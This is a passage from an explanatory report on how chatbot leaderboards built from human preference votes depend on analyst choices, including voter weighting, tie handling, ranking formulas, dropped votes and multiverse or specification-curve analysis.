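Voters on a public platform are people who found the site, liked using it and came back, not a random sample. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The mix also shifts over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Arena's voters as "a large and changing public". As the mix shifts, two models' relative ratings could drift even if neither model changed.

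Showdown verifies its users and allows each person one account, so Scale AI can report their demographics. Of these users, 58.2% are aged 18 to 34, 7.4% are 55 or over, and 88.6% have a college degree. Collecting more votes from the same kind of people would narrow the confidence intervals around young graduates' preferences but would not show what other people prefer.

This matters only if the missing people have different preferences. Post-stratification is the standard way to correct for it when they do:

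1. Choose a target population, such as the adults of one country.
2. Divide the voters into groups whose shares of that population are known, for example by age.
3. Estimate preferences separately within each group.
4. Average the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the target population instead of its share of the votes.

Suppose 10,000 people each vote once on models A and B. Of these, 8,000 are under 55, and 56% of them choose A. The other 2,000 are 55 or over, and 35% of them choose A. That makes 5,180 votes for A, or 51.8%, so A leads by about 13 points on the Elo scale. In the target population, however, 40% of adults are 55 or over:

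- Under 55: 0.60 × 56% = 33.6%.
- 55 and over: 0.40 × 35% = 14.0%.
- Total for A: 47.6%.

B now leads by about 17 points. The margin of error is about one percentage point in both calculations, so each analyst could report a statistically significant winner. The order flips when the older group's share passes 28.6%.

Post-stratification assumes that the voters in a group resemble the people in that group who didn't vote. A 60-year-old who compares chatbots for fun may not have the same tastes as other 60-year-olds, and weighting by age can't fix that. Post-stratification also relies heavily on small groups. To bring Showdown's oldest users up to 40% of the total, an analyst would have to count each of them 5.4 times.

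### HUMAINE

Prolific recruits voters for its HUMAINE platform with this correction in mind. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them in 22 groups. These were three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

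Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to both models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or a tie on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model interacted, trust and safety, and which model was better overall. This produced 119,890 judgements from about 24,000 comparisons.

The analysis uses a hierarchical version of the Bradley-Terry model, with a separate term for ties. Each model has a baseline skill, plus an adjustment for every age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. For a given voter:

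advantage of A over B = (skill_A − skill_B) + (adjustments_A − adjustments_B) / √3

Each model's adjustment for a voter is the sum of its adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, divided by √3 to keep the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. "Hierarchical" means that the regression also estimates how much groups differ. It pulls the adjustments towards zero when a group has few votes or when groups hardly differ. This prevents the erratic estimates that small groups would get if each group were ranked separately. The team then adds the census-weighted average of each model's adjustments to its baseline skill.

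Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 came second, followed by Mistral's Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3, which were close together.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked 1st in the US and 2nd in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but 5th and 10th among those 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries.

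Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could swap places by chance. But chance should affect all three kinds of group about equally, since they had similar numbers of comparisons, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference.

The census weights will usually move a model less than its rank varies between groups. A model's adjustments for the three age bands average to zero, so a population split evenly among them would leave its baseline skill unchanged. The weights matter more when the age bands differ more in size. For example, a hypothetical model that gains 35 points among people under 35, loses 35 among those 55 and over, and is unaffected in between would gain 18 points overall with Showdown's mix of ages. This is about the gap between first and third place on Arena's November 2026 board.

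A model's rank depends on what voters are asked to judge as well as on who votes. Grok 3 ranked 2nd for task performance but 8th for communication style, and Magistral Medium ranked 2nd for smooth interaction but 12th for trust and safety.

One weakness is that the regression adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together. If older Conservatives have tastes that neither age nor politics predicts separately, the regression will miss them. To weight such groups properly, an analyst would need each combination's share of the population. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates and found that combinations of two characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of the variation in those rates, depending on the pair and the country, though some UK combinations were very small. Tie rates don't measure which models people prefer, so we can't use them to work out how much the ranking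 would change. The weights also leave out gender, education and income.

### What an average taste hides

People of the same age can disagree too. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026), Fradkin, Si and Zervas analysed about 128,000 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Their regression estimated each style feature's average coefficient and how widely the coefficient varies around that average.

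With accuracy and other features held fixed, a voter with average tastes preferred an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. A perfect answer beat one scored 7 for accuracy only 57% of the time. Accuracy still had the largest effect overall, because voters penalized bad answers much more heavily. An answer scored 7 beat one scored 3 in 73% of cases. The judge scored correctness and ignored helpfulness, so the preference for length may include a preference for more complete answers.

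The table shows how much tastes vary. Fradkin and colleagues report the shares for length, tables and emoji, and the other two follow from the first two columns.

| Feature | Average coefficient | Standard deviation across users | Share who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Tables | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | about 41% |
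| Links | −0.06 | 1.5 | about 52% |

Voters differ widely in how emoji affect their choices. At the average coefficient, an answer with emoji beats an otherwise identical one without them 52.5% of the time. The win rate is 75% for a voter whose emoji coefficient is one standard deviation above the average, and 29% for a voter one standard deviation below. An analyst who saw only the average coefficient might therefore conclude that emoji hardly matter.

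Style adjustment uses only voters' average preference for a style. It would subtract about 17 points from a model that always uses emoji when its rival never does. For the 46% of voters who dislike emoji, it should add points instead, because the emoji already made them less likely to vote for the model. The problem is much smaller for length, where 91% of voters have preferences in the same direction.

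Differences in users' tastes can change which model is best for them. Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with the estimated range of tastes and compared ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro suited the average user best, but 53% of the simulated users would have been better off with another model.

The "46% of users" figure may not describe a fixed group of people. Arena's data link few battles to the same voter, and most of those links are within one sitting, so the regression treats every battle as if it came from a different person. It therefore can't distinguish between 46% of people always disliking emoji and everyone disliking them 46% of the time, perhaps depending on their mood. Only the first would justify a separate ranking for each kind of person.

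Tracking individual raters would settle this, but most vote too rarely. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The personal rankings' average correlation with the overall ranking was only 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 using Elo scores. The team concludes that many users have fundamentally different preferences. But these users averaged 59 prompts each, or about six battles per model, so their rankings would differ a lot even if they all had the same tastes. The gap between the two correlations also suggests an effect of small samples, because the Bradley-Terry model gives more extreme scores than Elo when there are few votes. A better test would be to shuffle the votes among users and check whether the real personal rankings differ more than the shuffled ones.

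### Expert, reliable and frequent voters

Some analysts weight voters by how well they judge, regardless of what share of the population they represent. The simplest way to do this is to count only experts, as MOOVE does with clinicians. In the sample that Chiang and colleagues had experts rejudge, counting only the experts would widen GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Llama 2 13B from about 250 Elo points to about 350 without changing the order. Experts are most useful where an answer can be wrong. Their training gives them no special authority on emoji, and the lawyers' judgments in JudgmentBench suggest it may not keep them from being swayed by length.

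Where nobody has checked the voters' expertise, an analyst can estimate reliability from the votes. There is a good reason to try: Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that careless or malicious votes could move models by up to five places when they made up only 10% of the total. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter k a reliability θ:

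P(voter k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_k(b_A − b_B)))

If θ is zero, the voter chooses at random, and their votes don't affect the ranking. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the same principle for crowdsourced judgements in general. A negative θ means the voter tends to prefer the models that others rank lower.

Liu and colleagues tested a method that weights voters by reliability, using 2023 Arena votes on 20 models. When they altered some people's votes, the method identified the altered voters with about 90% accuracy. On the unaltered votes, the ranking hardly changed, except among a few mid-ranked models with similar scores. The one swap they explain in detail, Vicuna 7B overtaking Koala 13B, also appeared when they fitted all the votes at once without reliability weights.

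But this measures agreement with everyone else, so someone who consistently prefers short answers may look as unreliable as someone who clicks at random. In the earlier example with two age groups, suppose A and B were the only models and everyone had voted many times. The older voters mostly prefer B, so they would tend to get a negative θ. Liu and colleagues propose warning or excluding such people. Excluding them would raise A's share of the vote from 51.8% towards 56%, while post-stratification would give them more weight and put B ahead.

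Frequent voters are a separate concern because a few of them can change which chatbot wins. Liu and colleagues kept only the 42 people, out of roughly 13,000 voters, who had cast at least 50 votes each. Those 42 had cast 13% of all votes. Suppose that 95 people vote four times each and choose chatbot A over chatbot B 55% of the time, while five people vote 124 times each and choose A 45% of the time. B wins with 51.2% of the 1,000 votes. If each person counts equally, A wins with 54.5%, and if the analyst caps everyone at 20 votes, A wins with 52.9%.

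Capping the number of votes per person would probably change little on Showdown, where people with 20 or more battles account for under 5% of all battles. Outsiders can't apply a cap to Arena's 2025 data release because, as Moondra and colleagues point out, it doesn't identify the voters. Repeat voting also makes confidence intervals too narrow if they treat all votes as independent, because a hundred votes from one person carry less information about the public than single votes from a hundred people.

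### Choosing a mix of models

All these methods produce a single ranking, whereas a maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory, gives each model a probability. It sets the probabilities so that a model drawn at random with these probabilities would win, on average, at least half of its battles against any opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 100%.

The rule can handle cycles, such as the one in Arena's 2024 data, where Claude 2.1 beat Gemini Pro 58–42, Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 54–46, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 51–49. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 16/26, or 62%, Claude 2.1 gets 31% and Gemini Pro gets 8%. Small changes in the votes can change the lottery completely. If Claude 2.1 had won 51% of its battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of 49%, it would have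 beaten both rivals and received a probability of 100%.

An ordinary maximal lottery still pools everyone's votes first, so a large group can outvote a small one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robust version that keeps the groups separate. In its strictest form, it chooses the mix of chatbots whose worst result against any opponent in any group is as good as possible.

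For the two age groups above, the robust lottery picks B 71% of the time and A 29%, regardless of the groups' sizes. This mix wins 45.7% of battles against B among older voters and 45.7% against A among younger voters. Always picking B would win only 44% against A among younger voters, and always picking A would win only 35% against B among older voters.

Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena votes on 23 models by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the strictest robust lottery spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. They had the same effect across ethnic groups in the HUMAINE data.

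Some of the group differences rest on very few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Claude Opus 4 in three of the four languages, but those results come from only 5 comparisons in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. A rule that protects the worst-served group is especially sensitive to this noise, because a small group can look badly served by chance. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. A list of probabilities may not help a company much if it has to buy one model.

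### Whose preferences should count?

Some argue that everyone a chatbot may affect should have an equal say. Petrova and colleagues warn that companies that tune their models on feedback from a narrow, tech-savvy group may keep excluding everyone else. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes two ways to apply this idea to training: use only the ratings of a panel sampled from the existing raters to mirror the population, or give the raters different weights. Both require knowing who the raters are, which few preference datasets record. An exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which links each rating by its 1,500 participants to a personal profile and includes census-representative samples from the UK and the US.

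The other position gives more weight to people who use chatbots or understand the subject. Frequent users have seen more answers and are more affected by how a model tends to respond. Someone who would never open a chatbot has less at stake in the ranking, and a vote for a wrong answer about medicine arguably deserves no weight. But today's users are partly the people whom today's models already suit, so a ranking based on their votes could steer companies away from serving people who tried a chatbot and gave up.

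More data can't settle whether the ranking should represent the population, the current users or the experts. In the example with two age groups, more votes would only improve the estimates of the 56% and the 35%, and a census would only give the older group's share of the population. Votes also don't record how much people care, so equal weights treat a mild preference for bullet points the same as a strong need for plain language.

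If every group prefers the same model, no set of positive weights will change the winner. If the groups disagree, the analyst can publish each group's result, along with the share of the total at which the lead changes. Readers who know that A leads until people aged 55 and over make up 28.6% of the total can work out which model leads in their own population.

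## How much do ties, dropped votes and the ranking formula matter?

Weighting prompts or voters changes whose preferences a ranking describes. Other choices seem technical, such as how to count ties or which formula turns votes into scores. People argue about these choices much less than about style adjustment, so comparing their effects helps show how much style adjustment matters. If changing the formula reorders the models just as much, the effect of style adjustment isn't unusually large.

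### Three ways to count a tie

Ties made up 20.4% of the 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 models analysed in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). An analyst can drop ties, count each as half a win for both chatbots, or model them as a third outcome.

One formula for the third option, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, adds a threshold η to the Bradley-Terry model:

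P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_A − b_B − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_B − b_A − η)))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The threshold η is how much better one answer must seem before the voter picks it. If η is 0.405, or 70 points, two equally strong models each win 40% of their battles and tie in the other 20%. If η is zero, ties disappear and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Davidson published a similar model in 1970 with a different formula for the probability of a tie.

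The choice can reverse a ranking if some models tie much more often than others. Suppose models A and B have each fought 100 battles, all against model C:

| Battles | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| B against C | 38 | 20 | 42 | 65.5% | 59% |

B leads A by 41 points if the analyst drops ties, but A leads B by 7 points if each tie counts as half a win. Davidson's model would also put A first, because the strengths it estimates have to reproduce each chatbot's wins plus half its ties.

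If all models tie about equally often, counting each tie as half a win shrinks the gaps between their scores but doesn't change their order. With ties in 20% of battles, the 71-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's tie-free November 2026 board would shrink to about 57 points.

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 statistical models to the Arena votes, covering all three ways of handling ties. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of chatbot pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlations ranged from 0.96 to 1. At the lowest correlation, 2% of pairs change order, or about 165 of the 8,256 pairs among 129 chatbots. The leading chatbots kept their ranks, while lower-ranked ones moved more.

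Tie handling had more effect on how well the formulas predicted ties. A single threshold for all pairs predicted them poorly, so the team let the threshold vary from pair to pair. On the votes used for fitting, a version of the Rao-Kupper model with 20 tie settings for each chatbot cut the typical error in the number of ties per pair from 103.5 to 16.8. On held-back votes, its error was 66.4, barely below the single threshold's 67.4, which is a sign of overfitting. A version with half as many tie settings reduced the error on held-back votes to 32.1.

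Tie handling may matter more in safety ratings, where two harmless answers can leave a voter with nothing to choose between.

### Changing the formula

Elo updates a model's score after each battle as follows:

new score = old score + k × (result − predicted result)

The Elo formula counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. With k, which sets the size of each update, at the customary 32, beating an equal opponent adds 16 points, almost as much as the gap between first and third on the November board. Recent votes therefore count for more than earlier ones. This makes sense for chess players, who improve with practice, but not for a fixed version of a chatbot, which doesn't improve.

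Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each score is. Scores based on few battles change faster, and results against opponents with uncertain scores count for less. A Markov chain method ranks models higher the more time a random walk spends on them. Each step of the walk picks one of the current model's battles at random and goes to the winner with a probability of, say, 80%, and otherwise to the loser. The simplest formula is the average win rate.

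Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), the University of Michigan team mentioned earlier, tested these formulas in *Ranking Unraveled*. They used 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 battles per model, and SLAM, a small dataset of 11 models with 501 to 529 battles each. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each formula's ranking and the Bradley-Terry ranking.

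| Formula | Arena (uneven) | SLAM (even) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average win rate | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Glicko | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Markov chain | 0.81 | 0.97 |

All the formulas rank models roughly by win rate when every model has had a similar number of battles against similar opponents. The formulas differ in how they correct for uneven battles, and some don't correct for them at all. On the Arena data, the lowest correlation between any two formulas was 0.74, for Elo and the Markov chain.

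No ranking formula did best on every test. One test used groups of three models in which most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. On Arena, Bradley-Terry ranked the models in that order in 77% of groups, compared with 68% for Elo, 57% for Glicko and 51% for the Markov chain. But Elo was best at predicting how many battles each model would win in held-back votes.

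Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo, because its results depend on the order of the votes. When they averaged Elo scores over 10,000 random orderings of the SLAM votes and then repeated the process, two models swapped places. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for other datasets.

Three ranking formulas put the eight entries in the same order in *DashArena*, a benchmark by Wang and Deng (2026) in which seven AI models and human designers made interactive data dashboards. The formulas were Bradley-Terry, the average win rate and Thurstone-Mosteller (which replaces Bradley-Terry's logistic curve with a normal one). The rankings used 3,325 decisive verdicts from an AI judge, not from people. Every model had made one dashboard for each task, so the comparisons were fairly even.

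The choice of tasks mattered more. Giving each topic equal weight swapped two nearly tied models, and leaving out one topic at a time changed the order of up to two of the 28 model pairs. Rankings based on random sets of 25 of the 120 tasks had an average Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, so two or three pairs typically changed order.

### Dropping a few votes

Another way to test a ranking is to ask how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change it. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use a shortcut:

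1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Choose two models with close scores, such as those in first and second place.
3. Estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote. Surprising results, such as a strong model's loss to a weak one, tend to have the most influence.
4. Remove the votes that do most to hold the gap open, refit the model and check whether the order has changed.

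The refit confirms every reversal exactly. But the search can miss votes that change a ranking only when dropped together, so a smaller set than the one reported may exist, and failing to find a set that reverses a ranking doesn't prove that the ranking is robust.

The table shows some of the results. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the team removed a random 1% of the votes 100 times.

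| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share | Random trials in which the leader stayed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 100% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 100% |

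In this older release of Arena votes, two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. Removing two votes moves the second-place version to first. In both votes it lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas.

MT-Bench has 80 carefully written questions, and its human voters were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the voters' expertise made its ranking more robust than Arena's. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench's ranking from an AI judge was also much more robust than Arena's. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so wide gaps between them could explain much of the difference. The team's test on Arena shows how much gaps matter. After they deleted the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of 2, and after they deleted the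 second to fifth models, it took 63. The basketball result also suggests that gaps matter. Nobody votes on who wins a game, yet the top teams were close enough for 17 of 109,892 results to decide first place.

### The worst case and the typical case

Suppose A beats B in 510 of 1,000 battles and loses the other 490. If an analyst removes 21 of A's wins, B leads by 490 to 489. If the analyst instead removes 21 battles at random, B takes the lead only if all 21 are A's wins, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

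With 100,000 battles and the same 51% win rate, the analyst would have to remove 2,001 of A's wins to put B ahead, which is again about 2% of the votes. But A's lead is more than six standard errors from zero, compared with 0.6 in the smaller sample. A lead can therefore be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes.

When Huang and colleagues removed 0.1% of the votes at random, or about 57 votes, the leader stayed first in 97% of trials, so the finding about Arena doesn't mean that the ranking is arbitrary. For each of the two votes, GPT-5.1 judged the losing answer clearly better, but the voters weren't necessarily careless or mistaken. Deleting votes because they are surprising will bias the ranking towards the models that are already ahead.

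Shared ranks help only somewhat. Under Arena's former rule for sharing them, removing 29 votes (0.05%) still changed which models were in first place.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran similar tests on seven datasets, two of them from sport, in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They had to drop five votes to change the leader in the same Arena release, compared with two in the earlier test. Both counts are only the smallest that each search found, so the exact numbers matter less than how small they are.

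They also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models must end up with its whole confidence interval above the other's. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes to the votes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, for example, it took 19 dropped votes instead of 2.

Even a worst-case removal of votes has little effect on the ranking as a whole. Removing 30 Arena votes chosen to disrupt the order of all 64 models as much as possible lowered Kendall's correlation with the original ranking only to about 0.994, which means about six of the 2,016 model pairs changed order.

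### Removing a whole model

An analyst must also choose which models to include. Removing a model can reorder the others because the regression compares models partly through shared opponents. If A and B have rarely met but both have often faced C, their results against C largely determine the gap between them. Without C, the gap depends on their results against other opponents, which may be better or worse.

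Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from each dataset, along with all its votes. On Arena, this removed 6.2% of the votes and changed the rank of 28 other models, one by ten places. On MT-Bench, it removed 30.3% of the votes but changed no other model's rank. Models that had been compared with many others tended to have the most influence, so excluding a few obscure models should usually matter less.

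### How does style adjustment compare?

The studies can be compared by the share of model pairs that change order. This share can be calculated directly from Kendall's correlation. For studies that report other correlations, the table gives an estimate that assumes scores are roughly normally distributed. For the French formatting adjustment, the estimate is about 6%, close to the 5.3% of battles in which the raw and adjusted ratings favour different models.

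| Change | Data | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry to win rate or Thurstone-Mosteller | DashArena | 0% |
| Removing the most influential model | Arena, older release | 1.5% |
| Different tie handling and related settings | Arena, 2024 | up to 2% |
| Adjusting for formatting | Compar:IA | about 6% |
| Bradley-Terry to Elo | Arena, uneven battles | about 11% |
| Adjusting for 13 style features | Compar:IA | about 12% |
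| Bradley-Terry to Glicko or Markov chain | Arena, uneven battles | about 19% |

By this measure, style adjustment reorders models more than tie handling does, and about as much as switching from Bradley-Terry to Elo. The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different models and any change reorders more pairs when many models have similar scores.

Close scores also explain why Ameli and colleagues found the top of Arena stable while Huang and colleagues found it fragile. Ameli and colleagues used the 2024 votes, in which ChatGPT-4o and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro scored clearly above the rest. Huang and colleagues used an older release, in which two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied for first, so nearly any analyst choice could reverse their order.

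Few of these choices can close a wide gap between models, because most of them shift scores only slightly or shrink all the gaps together. Style adjustment can close one when a model has an unusual style, as GPT-5.3 does on Compar:IA.

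## How is a multiverse or specification-curve analysis run on preference votes?

Testing choices one at a time can miss their combined effect. A model might keep its lead if an analyst either changes the tie rule or keeps only hard prompts, but lose it if the analyst does both. A multiverse analysis catches such cases because it runs all the defensible combinations of choices. A specification curve plots the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Social scientists developed both methods to check published findings, and both work on chatbot votes with few changes.

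### Where the methods come from

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalyzing two studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius. The original analysis had found that single women reported being less religious on the fertile days of their cycle, while women in relationships reported being more religious. Turning the survey answers into a data set required five choices, such as which days count as fertile. After removing contradictory combinations, Steegen et al. had 120 versions of the first study's data and 210 of the second's. The effect was statistically significant in 7 of the 120 and 88 of the 210.

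In the second study, the results depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". If the analyst counted them as in a relationship, most versions showed no significant effect. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer survey question would have removed this choice and cut the number of versions to 40 and 70, which they call deflating the multiverse.

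*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; journal version 2020) added a standard plot and a test of all the results together. Its main example was a claim by Kiju Jung and co-authors that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 combinations of choices, including which storms to leave out and which regression to use. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Nearly all showed more deaths for feminine names, but only 37 were statistically significant.

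Another of their examples was a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to real employers and found that applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back. These applicants got fewer calls in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and let each choose its own specification for testing whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables, and their estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and the ratings they gave one another's analyses explained little of the spread, so choosing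 the best-rated analysis would not have settled the question.

### From a claim to 648 specifications

Applied to votes, the procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim and its estimand.
2. List the choices and the defensible options for each.
3. Remove combinations that are invalid, contradictory or redundant.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that remains.
5. Plot the results in order of size, with the choices marked underneath.
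6. Test the results jointly by resampling.
7. Work out which choices account for the spread.

Suppose the claim is that voters prefer model A to model B. Each specification then produces one number, the gap between the two model coefficients. A realistic design could use these options:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Length | no adjustment; difference divided by sum; plain difference; capped difference | 4 |
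| Formatting | no adjustment; headers, lists and bold text separately; one combined count | 3 |
| Tone | no adjustment; labels from a language model | 2 |
| Prompts | all; hard only; coding only | 3 |
| Voter weights | every vote equal; every person equal; census weights | 3 |
| Ties | dropped; half a win each; a third outcome | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 648 specifications.

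The list should exclude invalid choices, such as counting text that a chatbot wrote after the vote, and redundant ones, such as dividing every length difference by 500. The available data may rule out others. Arena's 2025 release doesn't identify voters, so an outside analyst could only weight every vote equally, which leaves 216 specifications.

Some specifications will also fail to run. For example, if a filter leaves a model with only wins, the model's best-fitting strength is infinite. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend reporting such failures, which published papers usually leave out. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an analyst dropped a specification because it failed or because its result was unwelcome.

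### Eight specifications from Arena's 2024 tables

The tables that LMSYS published in August 2024 already contain a small multiverse. LMSYS applied four style adjustments to each of two sets of prompts (all prompts and hard prompts only), which makes eight specifications. The table shows five models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2 and OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | All: none | All: length | All: formatting | All: both | Hard: none | Hard: length | Hard: formatting | Hard: both |
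|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

ChatGPT-4o ranks first in all eight specifications, but it leads alone in only six because it shares first place in the last two columns. GPT-4o-mini ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the raw ranking on all prompts and trails it in the other seven specifications. It trails Grok-2 in all eight.

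The claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outranks Grok-2 does worse. Claude is ahead in four specifications, tied in two and behind in two. Sorting them by the size of Claude's lead gives a specification curve in table form:

| Claude's lead over Grok-2, in places | Prompts | Length adjusted? | Formatting adjusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | all | no | no |
| −1 | all | yes | no |
| 0 | all | no | yes |
| 0 | hard | no | no |
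| +1 | all | yes | yes |
| +1 | hard | yes | no |
| +2 | hard | no | yes |
| +3 | hard | yes | yes |

The median result, a lead of half a place for Claude, is nearly useless. Sorting the results by estimand is more informative, because most of the disagreement comes from estimating two different quantities. With no style adjustment, Grok-2 is ahead across all prompts and level with Claude on hard ones. With the full adjustment, Claude is ahead on both sets.

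The same thing happens with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o-mini leads by ten places in both raw rankings, but Opus leads in both fully adjusted ones. The overall count looks like a toss-up because each model is ahead in three specifications and they tie in two.

Ranks are a crude measure for this purpose because, under Arena's former rule for shared ranks, a model with few votes and a wide confidence interval could outrank one with a higher score. LMSYS released votes and code with the article, so an analyst could use score gaps instead. The eight specifications also leave out tie rules, voter weights and tone. ChatGPT-4o kept first place across them, but this was a much easier test than the 648-specification design would be.

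### Which choice drives the spread?

A reader can find the influential choices by eye when there are eight results, but when there are 648, analysts often fit a second regression that predicts each result from the choices behind it and use the coefficients to see which choices matter. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) shows that these second regressions often fit poorly. The simplest ones assume that each choice has the same effect regardless of the other choices, which is often false.

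Their alternative, DECIDE, uses the results directly. It groups specifications that differ in only one choice, measures how much the result varies within each group, and averages over the groups.

Across the four style adjustments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Grok-2 ranges from −4 to +1 places on all prompts and from 0 to +3 on hard prompts. These ranges span 5 and 3 places, an average of 4. Changing the set of prompts while keeping the style adjustment fixed shifts the lead by 4, 2, 2 and 2 places, an average of 2.5. Style adjustment therefore matters more than the choice of prompts in this comparison.

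Part of that difference arises because style has four options and prompts have two. If we keep only the raw and fully adjusted rankings, so that each choice has two options, the averages are 4 places for style and 3 for prompts. Moving to hard prompts raises Claude four places in the raw ranking but only two after any style adjustment, so the effects of the two choices aren't additive even in this small example.

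Instead of the average, an analyst worried about cherry-picking could report the largest range for each choice, which is 5 places for style and 4 for prompts. Rewolinski and colleagues tested DECIDE on five real multiverses and found its estimates were stable. DECIDE measures how much a choice matters but can't show which option is right.

### Testing all the specifications together

The joint test checks whether the whole set of results is more extreme than chance would produce. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the 37 significant ones in the real data are no evidence of an effect (p = 425/500 = 0.85).

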